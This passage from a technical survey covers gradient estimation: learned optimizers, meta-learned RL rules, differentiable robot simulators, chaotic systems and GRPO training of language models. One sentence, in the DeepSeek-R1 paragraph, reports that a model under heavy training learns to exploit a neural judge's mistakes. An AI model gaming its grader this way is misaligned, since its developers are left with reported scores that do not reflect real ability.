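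The learned optimizer Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. VeLO took 4,000 chip-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is several hundred thousand times more, though the chips differ. Celo2 needed less compute because it combined a simple design that normalises the optimizer's updates with more varied meta-training. For each weight matrix, it also orthogonalises the update, which evens out its size across directions, and then rescales it. This fixed step prevents the learned part from producing an update of the wrong overall size. Celo2 stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in its meta-training.

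In July 2026 Huang and colleagues published ELO, a method for meta-training existing learned optimizer designs on longer inner runs. They observed that inner runs usually start from random weights, so most meta-training covers the early steps, which the optimizer soon learns to handle. Failures occur later in the run, when errors have accumulated.

ELO saves the state of the previous inner run at the point where its loss was lowest, just before training stalled or diverged. The next run resumes from that state 80 per cent of the time and otherwise starts afresh. Each segment is only 50 steps long, but resuming repeatedly lets meta-training reach tens of thousands of steps into a run. The outer loop estimates the gradient with persistent ES.

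Resuming on its own made meta-training unstable, because the learned optimizer started with the hardest parts of training. Huang and colleagues added a hand-written expert optimizer. At first the expert's updates drive the inner run, and the learned optimizer only has to imitate their direction and size. Its own updates then gradually take over, and the objective shifts from imitation to lowering the loss, so the learned optimizer can end up better than the expert. Adam was the best expert for the simple design with 39 inputs. For Celo2 it was Muon, which also orthogonalises its updates.

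All of this meta-training used four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images and a network with a single layer of 32 units. Meta-training the Celo2 design took 6 hours 25 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and the simpler design took 4 hours 23 minutes. Huang and colleagues then used the finished optimizers to train much larger networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage of validation images that each network classified correctly.

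| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (hand-written) | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple design | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple design with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The simple design's 43-point gain on the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) came entirely from changes to its meta-training, since the optimizer's architecture stayed the same. The learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) than AdamW to reach these scores.

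Celo2 with ELO also reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon when training language models of 30 and 124 million parameters. With 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was best, though ELO still improved on plain Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-written optimizers do.

The wins on the two smaller language models deserve some caution because neither model was a fully independent test. Huang and colleagues chose the expert by its results on the 30-million-parameter model and the 80 per cent resume rate by results on the 124-million-parameter one. The time on one H100 also excludes the computing used to make those choices. A learned optimizer still has settings to tune, and they tried seven learning rates for each method, learned or hand-written.

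*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) instead compares a learned optimizer with Adam and plain gradient descent at their default settings, on types of network that its meta-training did not include. A win would save users some tuning, but it would not show that the learned optimizer beats a well-tuned Adam.

### DiscoRL and the case for meta-gradients

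Reinforcement learning has a similar two-loop problem. An agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, using an update rule that researchers normally write by hand. DiscoRL, a method published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, learns this rule with meta-gradients, whereas most work on learned optimizers uses ES.

In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network defines the loss that agents minimise. The agents also make some predictions with no predefined meaning, which the meta-network can learn to use. A large population of agents learns in parallel, each in its own environment and all sharing one meta-network. The method then uses the agents' performance to compute a meta-gradient, which indicates how to change the meta-network so that agents learn better.

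Oh and colleagues meta-trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then applied it without further meta-training to two other collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those two collections to the meta-training to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules across these benchmarks, and that the rule improved when meta-trained on more, and more varied, environments.

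Computing a meta-gradient means differentiating through updates that already contain gradients, which takes a great deal of memory. To make this feasible, Oh and colleagues used checkpointing and mixed-mode differentiation, which combines forward and backward passes. They also used lower-precision arithmetic where possible and moved parameters that weren't needed out of the accelerator's memory. Every run was deterministic and could restart from a saved state, so hardware failures did not ruin it.

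These techniques reduce the memory and time needed for a meta-gradient, but they do not stop it from exploding. The usual protection in reinforcement learning is truncation. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers typically apply meta-gradients over short, fixed-length stretches of an agent's learning and accept the bias. DiscoRL's structure probably also helps, because the meta-network changes only the loss, so a conventional optimizer still makes the updates, and averaging over many agents reduces the noise.

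Backpropagation has a clear advantage when the learned rule has many parameters, because the noise in an ES estimate grows with their number. But Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution often found better reinforcement-learning algorithms than meta-gradients did, so DiscoRL does not show that meta-gradients are generally better for learning rules.

### Comparing ways to learn a rule

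Most papers on learned rules compare them only with hand-written rules. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of producing rules for different parts of reinforcement learning.

| Learned component | What it replaces | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | The penalty in PPO that discourages large changes to the agent's behaviour | 7, no memory |
| LPG | The rule for updating the agent's behaviour and predictions | 6 kinds per time step, with memory |
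| OPEN | The optimizer, with extra information about problems common in reinforcement learning | 12, with and without memory |
| No Features | The optimizer, with only basic information | Weight, gradient and momentum, no memory |

They first trained each component as a neural network, using meta-gradients for LPG and ES for the rest. They then tried distillation, in which a second network, either the same size or with layers half as wide, learns to reproduce the outputs of the first. They also tried symbolic distillation, which searches for a short formula that matches the network's outputs. Finally, they asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to improve a hand-written rule, using the scores of its earlier attempts.

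The language model found effective rules from few evaluations, provided it had a good rule to start from. PPO's own penalty is a good starting point for LPO, but one is harder to find for a component with no strong hand-written equivalent. Copying a network into another network sometimes improved performance, and the copying itself needed no extra data from the environments. Goldie and colleagues recommend trying it routinely. Formulas worked poorly for rules with memory or many inputs, so they are a better fit for LPO, which has seven inputs and no memory, than for LPG or OPEN.

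Each evaluation means training an agent in a simulator, so the number of evaluations matters. Goldie and colleagues left out direct symbolic evolution because it takes too many. That method mutates and recombines formulas and scores each one by training with it. The search that produced the Lion optimizer tested 30,000 candidate programs in a single run, even though it started from hand-written optimizers. Searches guided by a language model typically test tens of candidates.

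## Optimising through physical simulators

Engineers who train robots in simulation can often choose between the two kinds of gradient estimate. One uses the derivatives of the robot's motion with respect to its commands, which a differentiable simulator provides. The other uses only a score for the robot's performance, which any simulator can provide. Most robot controllers still learn from scores alone, usually with PPO, largely because a robot's feet land, slip and lift off many times in a few seconds, and each of these contact events can make the derivatives unreliable.

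### How contact spoils a gradient

Simulators often model contact as a stiff spring. When a foot sinks a distance d into the ground, a force k·d pushes it back, where k is the spring's stiffness. Over one time step Δt, a small change in the foot's height changes its velocity by kΔt/m times that amount, where m is the mass. For a mass of 1 kg and a step of 0.01 seconds, this factor is 0.1 if k is 10 and 10 if k is 1,000. Stiffer contact is more realistic, but it makes the entries of the Jacobians larger. The gradient is still correct on average, but its variance rises.

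Suh and colleagues measured the effect on a task in which one block pushes another towards a target over 200 steps. Learning was faster with the pathwise gradient at k = 10 and with the score-function estimate at k = 1,000.

A true jump in the objective makes the pathwise gradient wrong on average, so more samples do not help. Suppose a robot pushes a box along a table and earns 1 point per unit of force. At a force of 1, the box falls off the edge and the score drops by 3. The robot applies a force of θ = 0.9 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

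The score has a slope of 1 on both sides of the edge, so every sampled slope is 1, and the pathwise estimate is 1 with zero variance, however many samples are taken. If θ rises by 0.001, every run gains 0.001 points. The edge is one standard deviation from the centre of the noise, where the bell curve has a height of 2.42, so another 0.242 per cent of runs go over the edge and lose 3 points each. This lowers the average by 0.00726, for a net change of −0.00626, so the true slope is −6.26. The pathwise gradient has the wrong sign, and following it makes the robot push harder.

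In general, the true slope is the average of the sampled slopes plus the size of the jump times the density of samples at the jump. Backpropagation computes only the average, so it misses the effect of the jump.

Replacing the drop with a steep ramp only moves the missing term into a few rare samples, which small batches usually miss. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient estimate grows in inverse proportion to the ramp's width. Simulators use such ramps to model friction, and narrower ramps are more realistic but make the gradient noisier.

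### Mixing slopes and scores

Inverse-variance weighting fails on the box task for the same reason as on the step function, so Suh and colleagues added a check on accuracy. Their estimator gives weight α to the pathwise gradient and 1 − α to the score-function gradient, and chooses α to

minimise α²·V_P + (1 − α)²·V_S, subject to ε + α·B ≤ τ

V_P and V_S are the two variances, B is the distance between the two estimates, ε is the margin of error on the score-function estimate, and τ is the largest error the user will accept. The method uses the inverse-variance weight if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise lowers α to (τ − ε)/B.

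In the box task, if the score-function estimate is −6.26, ε = 1 and τ = 2, then B is 7.26 and α can be at most 0.14. At that limit the combined gradient is −5.26, which has the right sign. If ε is larger than τ, there are too few samples for a check, and the method uses the score-function estimate alone.

Suh and colleagues tested the three estimators on several contact tasks. In one, an object drags another by friction. The pathwise gradient improved performance fastest at first, until the object slid off and performance collapsed. In another, a paddle with 21 adjustable parameters had to bounce balls to a target, and the controller trained on pathwise gradients missed many of them. The mixed estimator solved both tasks, but only slightly faster than the score estimator alone. Its main benefit was that users didn't have to choose an estimator in advance, since it also relied on the pathwise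 gradient for soft contacts, where that gradient worked better.

In April 2026 Onoda and colleagues reran these experiments. One of them, Paavo Parmas, had co-developed the inverse-variance method that Suh and colleagues criticised. Onoda's team confirmed that the bias is real and that inverse-variance weighting fails on the tasks with jumps. But the mixed estimator worked only when they tuned τ for each task, to values ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, ε tended to exceed τ, so the method ignored the slopes even where they were reliable.

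Their replacement, called DDCG, uses a simpler test. If the objective is smooth and roughly quadratic near θ, its scores can vary a lot only if its slopes are large or vary too. The method trusts the slopes when

V_P + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c)·V_f/σ² − 2g²

where V_f is the variance of the scores, g is the length of the average slope and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The allowance covers sampling error, and c sets how far the objective may depart from a quadratic. On the box task V_f is 1.07, so with c = 0.3 the right-hand side is about 147. The left-hand side is zero, the test fails and the method switches to scores. Without the table edge, V_f is only 0.01 and the right-hand side is −0.6, so the test passes. Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 on every task, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about as well.

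Onoda and colleagues also dispute how much the bias matters in practice. They tested two standard simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant, with contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer than usual. The estimator of Suh and colleagues did not beat plain inverse-variance weighting at any setting of τ they tried. A version of inverse-variance weighting with a separate weight for each time step and each motor outperformed both. They conclude that variance, not bias, limits performance on these benchmarks.

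That conclusion may not extend to other simulators, because the one they used models contact with springs, which turn many jumps into steep slopes. Part of their evidence that bias is unimportant is that a bias detector did not help, but they had already shown that this detector works poorly. They did not try their own detector on these robots.

### Short windows with a learned value function

Truncation alone taught Ant to walk only within a narrow range of lengths, because it gives no credit for rewards beyond the cut. SHAC, which Jie Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an estimate of the missing rewards. It optimises

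r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H−1) + γ^H·V(s(H))

where r(t) is the reward at step t, H is the window length and γ is a discount slightly below 1. V is the value function, or critic, a network that learns to predict the total future reward from a given state. The backward pass starts at V and crosses at most H steps of the simulator.

*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) ran SHAC with H = 32 and γ = 0.99. If the reward is steady, the 32 simulated steps supply about 28 per cent of the objective and the critic supplies the rest. The method therefore depends heavily on the critic, but because the critic is a smooth network, its gradients are much better behaved than those of 1,000 simulated steps.

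Georgiev and colleagues also looked at how long the window should be. They derived a limit on the gap between the pathwise and score-function estimates that is proportional to

H·(½ + Bᴴ⁻¹)

where B is the largest slope of a single simulator step. If B is 1.1, doubling the window from 16 to 32 steps raises this limit more than eightfold. On Ant, the reward peaked at about 28 steps, which is close to the length of one stride.

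Their method, AHAC, adjusts the window during training. The simplest version ends the window whenever a contact slope exceeds a threshold, but this works for only one robot at a time. Thousands of robots simulated in parallel make contact at different moments, and standard software cannot cut each one's computation separately. The full version uses one window length for all of them and adjusts it using a penalty on large contact slopes. On Ant, the window settled at 29 steps. Fixing SHAC's window at 29 from the start raised its final reward from 1.16 to 1.23 times PPO's. Adapting the window raised it to 1.35, so the best length evidently changes as the robot learns. Adding improvements to the critic raised the reward further, to 1.41 times PPO's.

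The table shows the final reward on five running tasks, as a multiple of PPO's.

| Robot | Motors or muscles | PPO | SHAC | AHAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Anymal (four legs) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Humanoid legs with muscles | 152 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.64 |

On Ant, Georgiev and colleagues trained PPO for 3 billion steps, using 100 times as many samples and 10 times as much computing time as AHAC, and it still performed worse. They attribute this to the noise in score-function estimates, and AHAC's large gain on the robot with 152 muscles fits that explanation. All of these results come from a simulator with soft contacts, which favours pathwise gradients. They also note that moving such controllers to real robots remains difficult.

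### Humanoids and legged robots in 2026

Three papers from September and October 2026 apply pathwise gradients to more realistic contact. They differ in whether they use the simulator's exact slopes or alter them.

*VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) uses nearly exact gradients to train a single controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to imitate 40 recorded human motions. With realistic contact, all three SHAC runs in Lu and Chen's own simulator stopped within about four minutes because the gradients had exploded. In the batch that stopped one run, a single sample out of 131,072 had a gradient about 2 billion times the median, while the rest looked normal.

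Clipping the whole batch does not solve this, because it shrinks the useful samples as much as the bad one. Lu and Chen instead clip each sample's gradient to three times the batch median at every step of the backward pass, which alters 9 to 21 per cent of the samples and leaves the others unchanged. Without clipping, all three training runs of their final version diverged. Metz and colleagues found that clipping did not help on Ant, but they backpropagated through 400 steps, whereas Lu and Chen's windows have 64.

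They also use each gradient several times. The gradient gives every action a slightly better target, which the controller learns to produce over several ordinary training steps. Clipping keeps each target within 0.13 radians of the original action, where the gradient is still accurate.

A fast simulator makes this practical. Simulating one control step for 4,096 robots takes 1.21 milliseconds on one GPU, or 1.78 milliseconds with the gradient. Lu and Chen scored the controllers on a scale with a maximum of 1. Their method reached 0.82 in 20 minutes and 0.875 after three hours. PPO in the same simulator reached 0.64 after three hours and 0.70 after six, though each PPO configuration had only one run. SHAC with a looser safety limit reached 0.816 in three hours. The method needs many samples. Each update uses 4,096 windows of 64 steps, so the 3,200 updates needed to reach 0.82 take about 840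 million control steps, or over six months of robot time.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffContact* that an exact contact gradient assumes each contact stays in its current state, so for a planted foot it contains no information about what would happen if the foot lifted or slipped. Their method simulates hard contact in the forward pass and loosens the contact equations only in the backward pass, so that the gradient also points towards lifting and sliding. They trained a trotting controller for a four-legged robot with 100,000 samples, in under two minutes on a desktop computer. The controller worked on the real robot without further training, including on slippery ground and when people pushed the robot.

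The two results don't necessarily conflict. Lu and Chen's reward compares the robot with a reference motion at every step, so the reference already shows when each foot should lift. A robot that has to find its own gait doesn't have this guidance. Lu and Chen expect exact gradients to work less well when rewards are sparse.

*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of extreme contacts on the gradient by averaging. When a foot makes stiff contact, the method creates several copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities. It simulates them with the same actions and continues from their average state. The backward pass then averages the slopes of all the copies. Continuing from the average also changes the forward run slightly, because no single contact produced that state. The method still requires a smooth contact model,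 since averaging slopes cannot recover a true jump.

| Work | Gradient | Reported result | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Chen | Exact, except near two kinds of contact; outliers clipped | Higher score than PPO in less time | Not tested |
| Aditya and colleagues | Averaged over altered contacts | Fewer samples, less time and lower tracking error than PPO | Humanoid |
| Kim and colleagues | Altered in the backward pass only | 100,000 samples, under two minutes | Four-legged |

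Aditya and colleagues believe theirs is the first controller trained in a differentiable simulator to work on a real humanoid without further training. PPO has a much longer record on real robots and can use any simulator. Lu and Chen's simulator supports only one robot on flat ground.

### Long-run averages of chaotic systems

In some problems the objective is an average over a long run, such as the mean drag on a wing in turbulent air or the mean temperature in a climate model. The average may change smoothly with a setting θ even though individual runs are chaotic.

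A simple example is a pointer on a dial. Let x be its position as a fraction of a full turn. Each step doubles x, adds θ and drops any whole turns. After 50 steps, the slope of the position with respect to θ is 2⁵⁰ − 1, about 10¹⁵. But a typical run visits all parts of the dial equally often, whatever θ is, so the long-run average of any smooth function of the position has a true slope of zero. Running for longer makes the gradient worse, even though it makes the average more accurate.

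In 2000 Daniel Lea and colleagues demonstrated this problem for climate using the Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. They proposed averaging the gradients of many shorter runs, which helps only if each run is long enough to reflect the climate but short enough that its gradients don't explode.

Shadowing methods avoid the explosion by changing the starting point along with θ. On the dial, if θ rises by a small amount δ and the run starts from x − δ instead of x, the position after one step is 2(x − δ) + θ + δ = (2x + θ) − δ. The new run therefore stays exactly δ behind the old one. The slope of the position is −1 at every step instead of growing to 10¹⁵, and averaging the objective's slope over the whole dial gives zero, the correct value.

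For a general system, the method looks for small changes v(t) that obey

v(t+1) = J·v(t) + ∂f/∂θ

and stay as small as possible over the whole run. Here J is the Jacobian of the step. This is a least-squares problem that links all the time steps. For a state of a million numbers and 10,000 steps, it has 10 billion unknowns. Later versions need roughly one extra linearised run for each direction in which small changes grow. A small chaotic system may have only one such direction, but a turbulent flow can have thousands.

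The shadowing run can also be unusual for the new setting, which biases the estimated slope. Consider a map that stretches the part of the interval from 0 to θ over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and folds the remaining part back over it. A typical run covers the interval evenly for every θ, so its average is always ½ and the true slope of the average with respect to θ is zero. At θ = ½, a typical run visits the left and right parts equally often. The shadowing run for a slightly larger θ visits them in the same order, and so equally often, whereas a typical run at that θ would spend more time on the left. The average of the shadowing run is 1/(3 − 2θ), which has a slope of ½ at θ = ½. The method therefore gives a slope of ½ instead of zero, and a longer run does not remove this bias.

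### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes of backpropagation through time steps, even though weather is also chaotic. The objective is to minimise the forecast error a few days ahead, so the gradient has little time to explode. Small errors in the atmosphere double roughly every two days, so they grow only about threefold over three days.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then takes its own prediction as the next input. The developers first trained it on single steps, then gradually extended the backward pass to 12 steps, or three days. Its ten-day forecasts were more accurate than those of the leading conventional system on most measures. However, the longer training windows made its later forecasts lose fine detail, because a model that minimises average squared error does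 best by predicting a blend of the possible outcomes when the future is uncertain.

NeuralGCM, published in 2024 by Google researchers and colleagues, combines a conventional differentiable solver for large-scale air movement with a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. The researchers trained it on forecasts of up to a few days. Some versions could then simulate the climate for decades, even though the researchers had not differentiated through runs of that length. Some of these long simulations became unstable.

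## Training a model that contains discrete choices

Weather models and robot simulators work with numbers that can change by small amounts, but a language model chooses one word after another, and some networks choose which of their parts to use for each input. Backpropagation gets no usable gradient from such a choice. The standard remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the parameters. The average loss over all possible choices then has a gradient, but it is difficult to estimate with little compute.

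### A choice between two options

Suppose a model picks option B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a parameter, and option A otherwise. The loss is 4 under A and 5 under B, so training should push p towards 0. The average loss is 4 + p, so its exact gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.2.

This calculation needs the loss for every option. A model that makes 20 such choices in a row has about a million possible combinations, so training has to use sampled choices.

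The score-function estimate multiplies the loss of the sampled pick by the slope of that pick's log-probability. The slope is 1 − p = 0.8 for B and −p = −0.2 for A, so sampling B gives 5 × 0.8 = 4 and sampling A gives 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8. Over many samples these estimates average 0.16, the true gradient, but each one is far from it.

As in random search, subtracting a baseline from every loss removes most of this noise without changing the average gradient estimate. With the average loss, 4.2, as the baseline, the two possible estimates are 0.64 and 0.04. A baseline of 4.8 would make both estimates 0.16, but computing that baseline requires both losses, which are enough to compute the exact gradient.

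The other methods differentiate through the model, so they need a loss for mixtures of the options. Suppose a mixture with a share x of B has the loss 4 − 4x + 5x². This matches the real losses at x = 0 and x = 1 and has a minimum of 3.2 at x = 0.4.

Gumbel-softmax, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced, replaces the pick with a random mixture. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out the steps:

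1. For each option, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise −ln(−ln u).
2. Add the noise to the option's log-probability. Picking the option with the largest sum would sample A and B with exactly the right probabilities.
3. Instead of picking, divide the sums by a temperature τ and convert them into shares that add up to 1.

If u is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the sums are −0.41 and −0.94, so a discrete sample would be A, which has the larger sum. The relaxed sample is 37 per cent B at τ = 1 and 0.5 per cent B at τ = 0.1. Both mixtures change smoothly with θ, so backpropagation works.

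Straight-through estimation uses the actual discrete choice in the forward pass. In the backward pass it treats the choice as if it were the probability p, so the gradient estimate is the slope of the loss at the chosen option times p(1 − p). The slope is −4 at A and 6 at B, so the estimate is −0.64 if A is chosen and 0.96 if B is chosen. ReinMax, a 2023 refinement, in effect uses the average of the slopes at the two options.

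| Estimate at p = 0.2 | Average (own calculation) | Variance (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.16 | 0 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| Score function, baseline 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.05 | 0.089 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Straight-through | −0.32 | 0.41 |
| ReinMax | 0.16 | 1.3 |

### Noise, gaps and wrong slopes

The score function with a baseline clearly works best here, but only because the model makes a single choice. If the model made 100 such choices and their losses were added, the score-function estimate for each choice would multiply the slope of its log-probability by the total loss, which includes random variation from the other 99. The estimate's variance would rise from 0.058 to 2.6, although the true gradient would still be 0.16. The straight-through estimate for that choice would not change, because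 the slope of its own loss does not depend on the other choices. Engineers therefore tend to use score functions when they cannot differentiate the objective, and biased methods when a network contains many choices and everything after them is differentiable.

Gumbel-softmax fails because the relaxed model it trains differs from the real one. A mixture with 40 per cent of B has a lower loss than either real option, so training moves towards mixtures that the finished model cannot use. Lowering the temperature reduces this difference but increases the noise, as the table shows. Many training runs therefore start at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

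The straight-through estimate is the slope of the loss for mixtures of A and B, which the model never uses. At A, the slope of −4 correctly predicts that adding a little of B lowers the loss, but the model can only switch to B entirely, which raises the loss by 1. Gradient descent with this estimate raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 and settles there, with an average loss of 4.4. Always choosing A would give a loss of 4. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives the general rule that the estimate's bias is small when the objective is nearly linear in the choice and can be large otherwise.

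ReinMax is exact in this example because the loss is quadratic, and averaging the slopes at both ends of a quadratic gives the true difference. On other losses it is still an approximation, more accurate than straight-through but noisier. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) measured both methods on a network that compresses its input into a few discrete codes and then reconstructs it. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. The paper's own variants reduce ReinMax's noise but add some bias.

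*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) defends the straight-through method by arguing that a biased gradient is good enough for optimisation if its direction is useful, and reports that the method worked across the paper's applications. The argument is reasonable as long as someone checks the direction, for example by comparing it with the average of many score-function samples on a small version of the problem.

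### Low-precision weights and expert routing

Rounding a weight to save memory is also a discrete choice. The usual method keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, rounds it in the forward pass and applies the straight-through gradient to the copy. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.25 and the copy is 0.36, the network uses 0.25. Small updates change only the copy until it passes 0.375, when the weight the network uses jumps to 0.5. If a copy hovers around a threshold, the rounded weight can flip back and forth, so a low learning rate near the end of training helps. Google used this kind of training for the 4-bit versions of its Gemma 3 models in 2025.

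In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores many expert networks for each token and runs only the best few. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, runs 8 of 256 per mixture-of-experts layer. Developers mostly ignore the derivative of the choice itself. They multiply each chosen expert's output by a weight from the router, so that backpropagation can go through the weight. The router gets no direct information about the experts it skipped, so a few experts can end up processing all the tokens while the rest stop learning. DeepSeek-V3 counters this by raising the scores of underused experts and lowering those of overloaded ones.

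### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on language models is by far the largest use of gradients through discrete choices. The model writes a text y in reply to a question x, one token at a time, and a checker returns a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer or a passed test and 0 otherwise. The reward has no derivative. But the score-function estimate needs only the slope of the text's log-probability, and the network computes that probability itself:

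gradient = average of (r − b) · ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model generates y given x, b is a baseline and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so backpropagation works as it does in ordinary training on text. The reward only determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of each text.

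The baseline matters a great deal because every text contains thousands of choices. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain that the best baseline, under a condition on how rewards relate to the slopes, is the model's average reward on that particular question. PPO trains a critic to predict it, which takes a lot of computing for a large model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the model's other answers to the same question instead:

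1. Sample G answers to a question and mark each one.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
3. Move the weights along the average of each advantage times the slope of that answer's log-probability.

If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The full objective also limits the credit given to an answer once its probability under the updated model is far from its probability under the model that generated it, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

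*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known example. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Fixed rules and test suites checked the answers. The team avoided using neural networks as judges for reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training learns to exploit a judge's mistakes.

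### Where GRPO's noise comes from

Zhou and colleagues show that, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO gradient is an average over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes half the difference between the two rewards times the difference between the two log-probability slopes. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use this to split the mean squared error for B questions with G answers each:

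error = c₁/B + c₂/(B·G) + c₃/(B·G·(G − 1))

The c₁ term comes from the random choice of questions in the batch, since different questions give different gradients. The c₂ term comes from the randomness in the model's answers, and would remain even with a perfect baseline. The c₃ term is the noise from estimating the baseline with a small group of answers. If the total number of answers is fixed, larger groups mean fewer questions, and the best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

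Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios partway through training. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, c₃ was 291 times c₁, which makes the best group size about 18. For a task of converting numbers between bases, c₃ was 7 times c₁, so the best size is 3 or 4. The table uses their ratios to show how much other group sizes increase the error.

| Answers per question | GSM8K: extra error (own calculation) | Base conversion: extra error (own calculation) |
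|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | under 1% |
| 8 | 4% | 20% |
| 16 | under 1% | 74% |
| 64 | 10% | 420% |

On GSM8K, group sizes from 8 to 64 are all close to the best. The c₂ term makes up about 90 per cent of the remaining error, and only more answers in total can reduce it. The ratios come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Gong and colleagues measured only its last four layers, so larger models may differ. They also found that the best group size changes during training. They re-estimate it every 50 steps and report better results than with fixed sizes. Zhou and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had argued that one size suits a given model and dataset throughout training.

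A group of G answers contributes no gradient if the answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. For a question that the model solves with probability p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 44 per cent of groups would contribute no gradient with 8 answers per question, and 17 per cent with 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples new ones, which takes more computation per update.

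Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective as well as the noise. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on one question is exactly

σ · (average slope of the right answers − average slope of the wrong answers)

where σ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ². With the division, GRPO no longer maximises the success rate. Improving a question that the model solves 5 per cent of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias as one in which nearly decided questions dominate the updates, but the identity gives a milder picture. In a group split 7 to 1, the single odd answer does get a large advantage, yet σ is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The nearly decided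 question still moves the model less, just not as much less as it would without the division.

Dr. GRPO also changes how updates account for length. The original version averages over an answer's tokens, so a longer wrong answer can get a smaller penalty per token. Discarding groups whose answers all get the same reward also introduces a bias. For a question that the model solves 90 per cent of the time, with 8 answers per group, it nearly doubles the average credit for a right answer. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

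Longer texts add noise because every token in an answer gets the same credit, whether or not it contributed. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the variance that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A critic can give each token its own credit, but its errors bias the gradient, and larger batches don't remove that bias. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO with a critic generally performed best at small batch sizes. On mathematics problems, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO once batches reached 1,024 answers per update. On long tasks in a computer terminal it needed 2,048, though they ran each of those experiments only once. The choice therefore depends on how many answers a developer can generate per step, and a critic suits tasks that take an agent hours. Evolution strategies avoid the dependence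 on length by perturbing the weights instead of sampling tokens.

### When the gradient carries almost no information

All these estimates are useful only if the accurate gradient points in a direction that improves the model. It does not in the parity problem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, where a network has to tell whether a hidden subset of d positions contains an odd or even number of ones.

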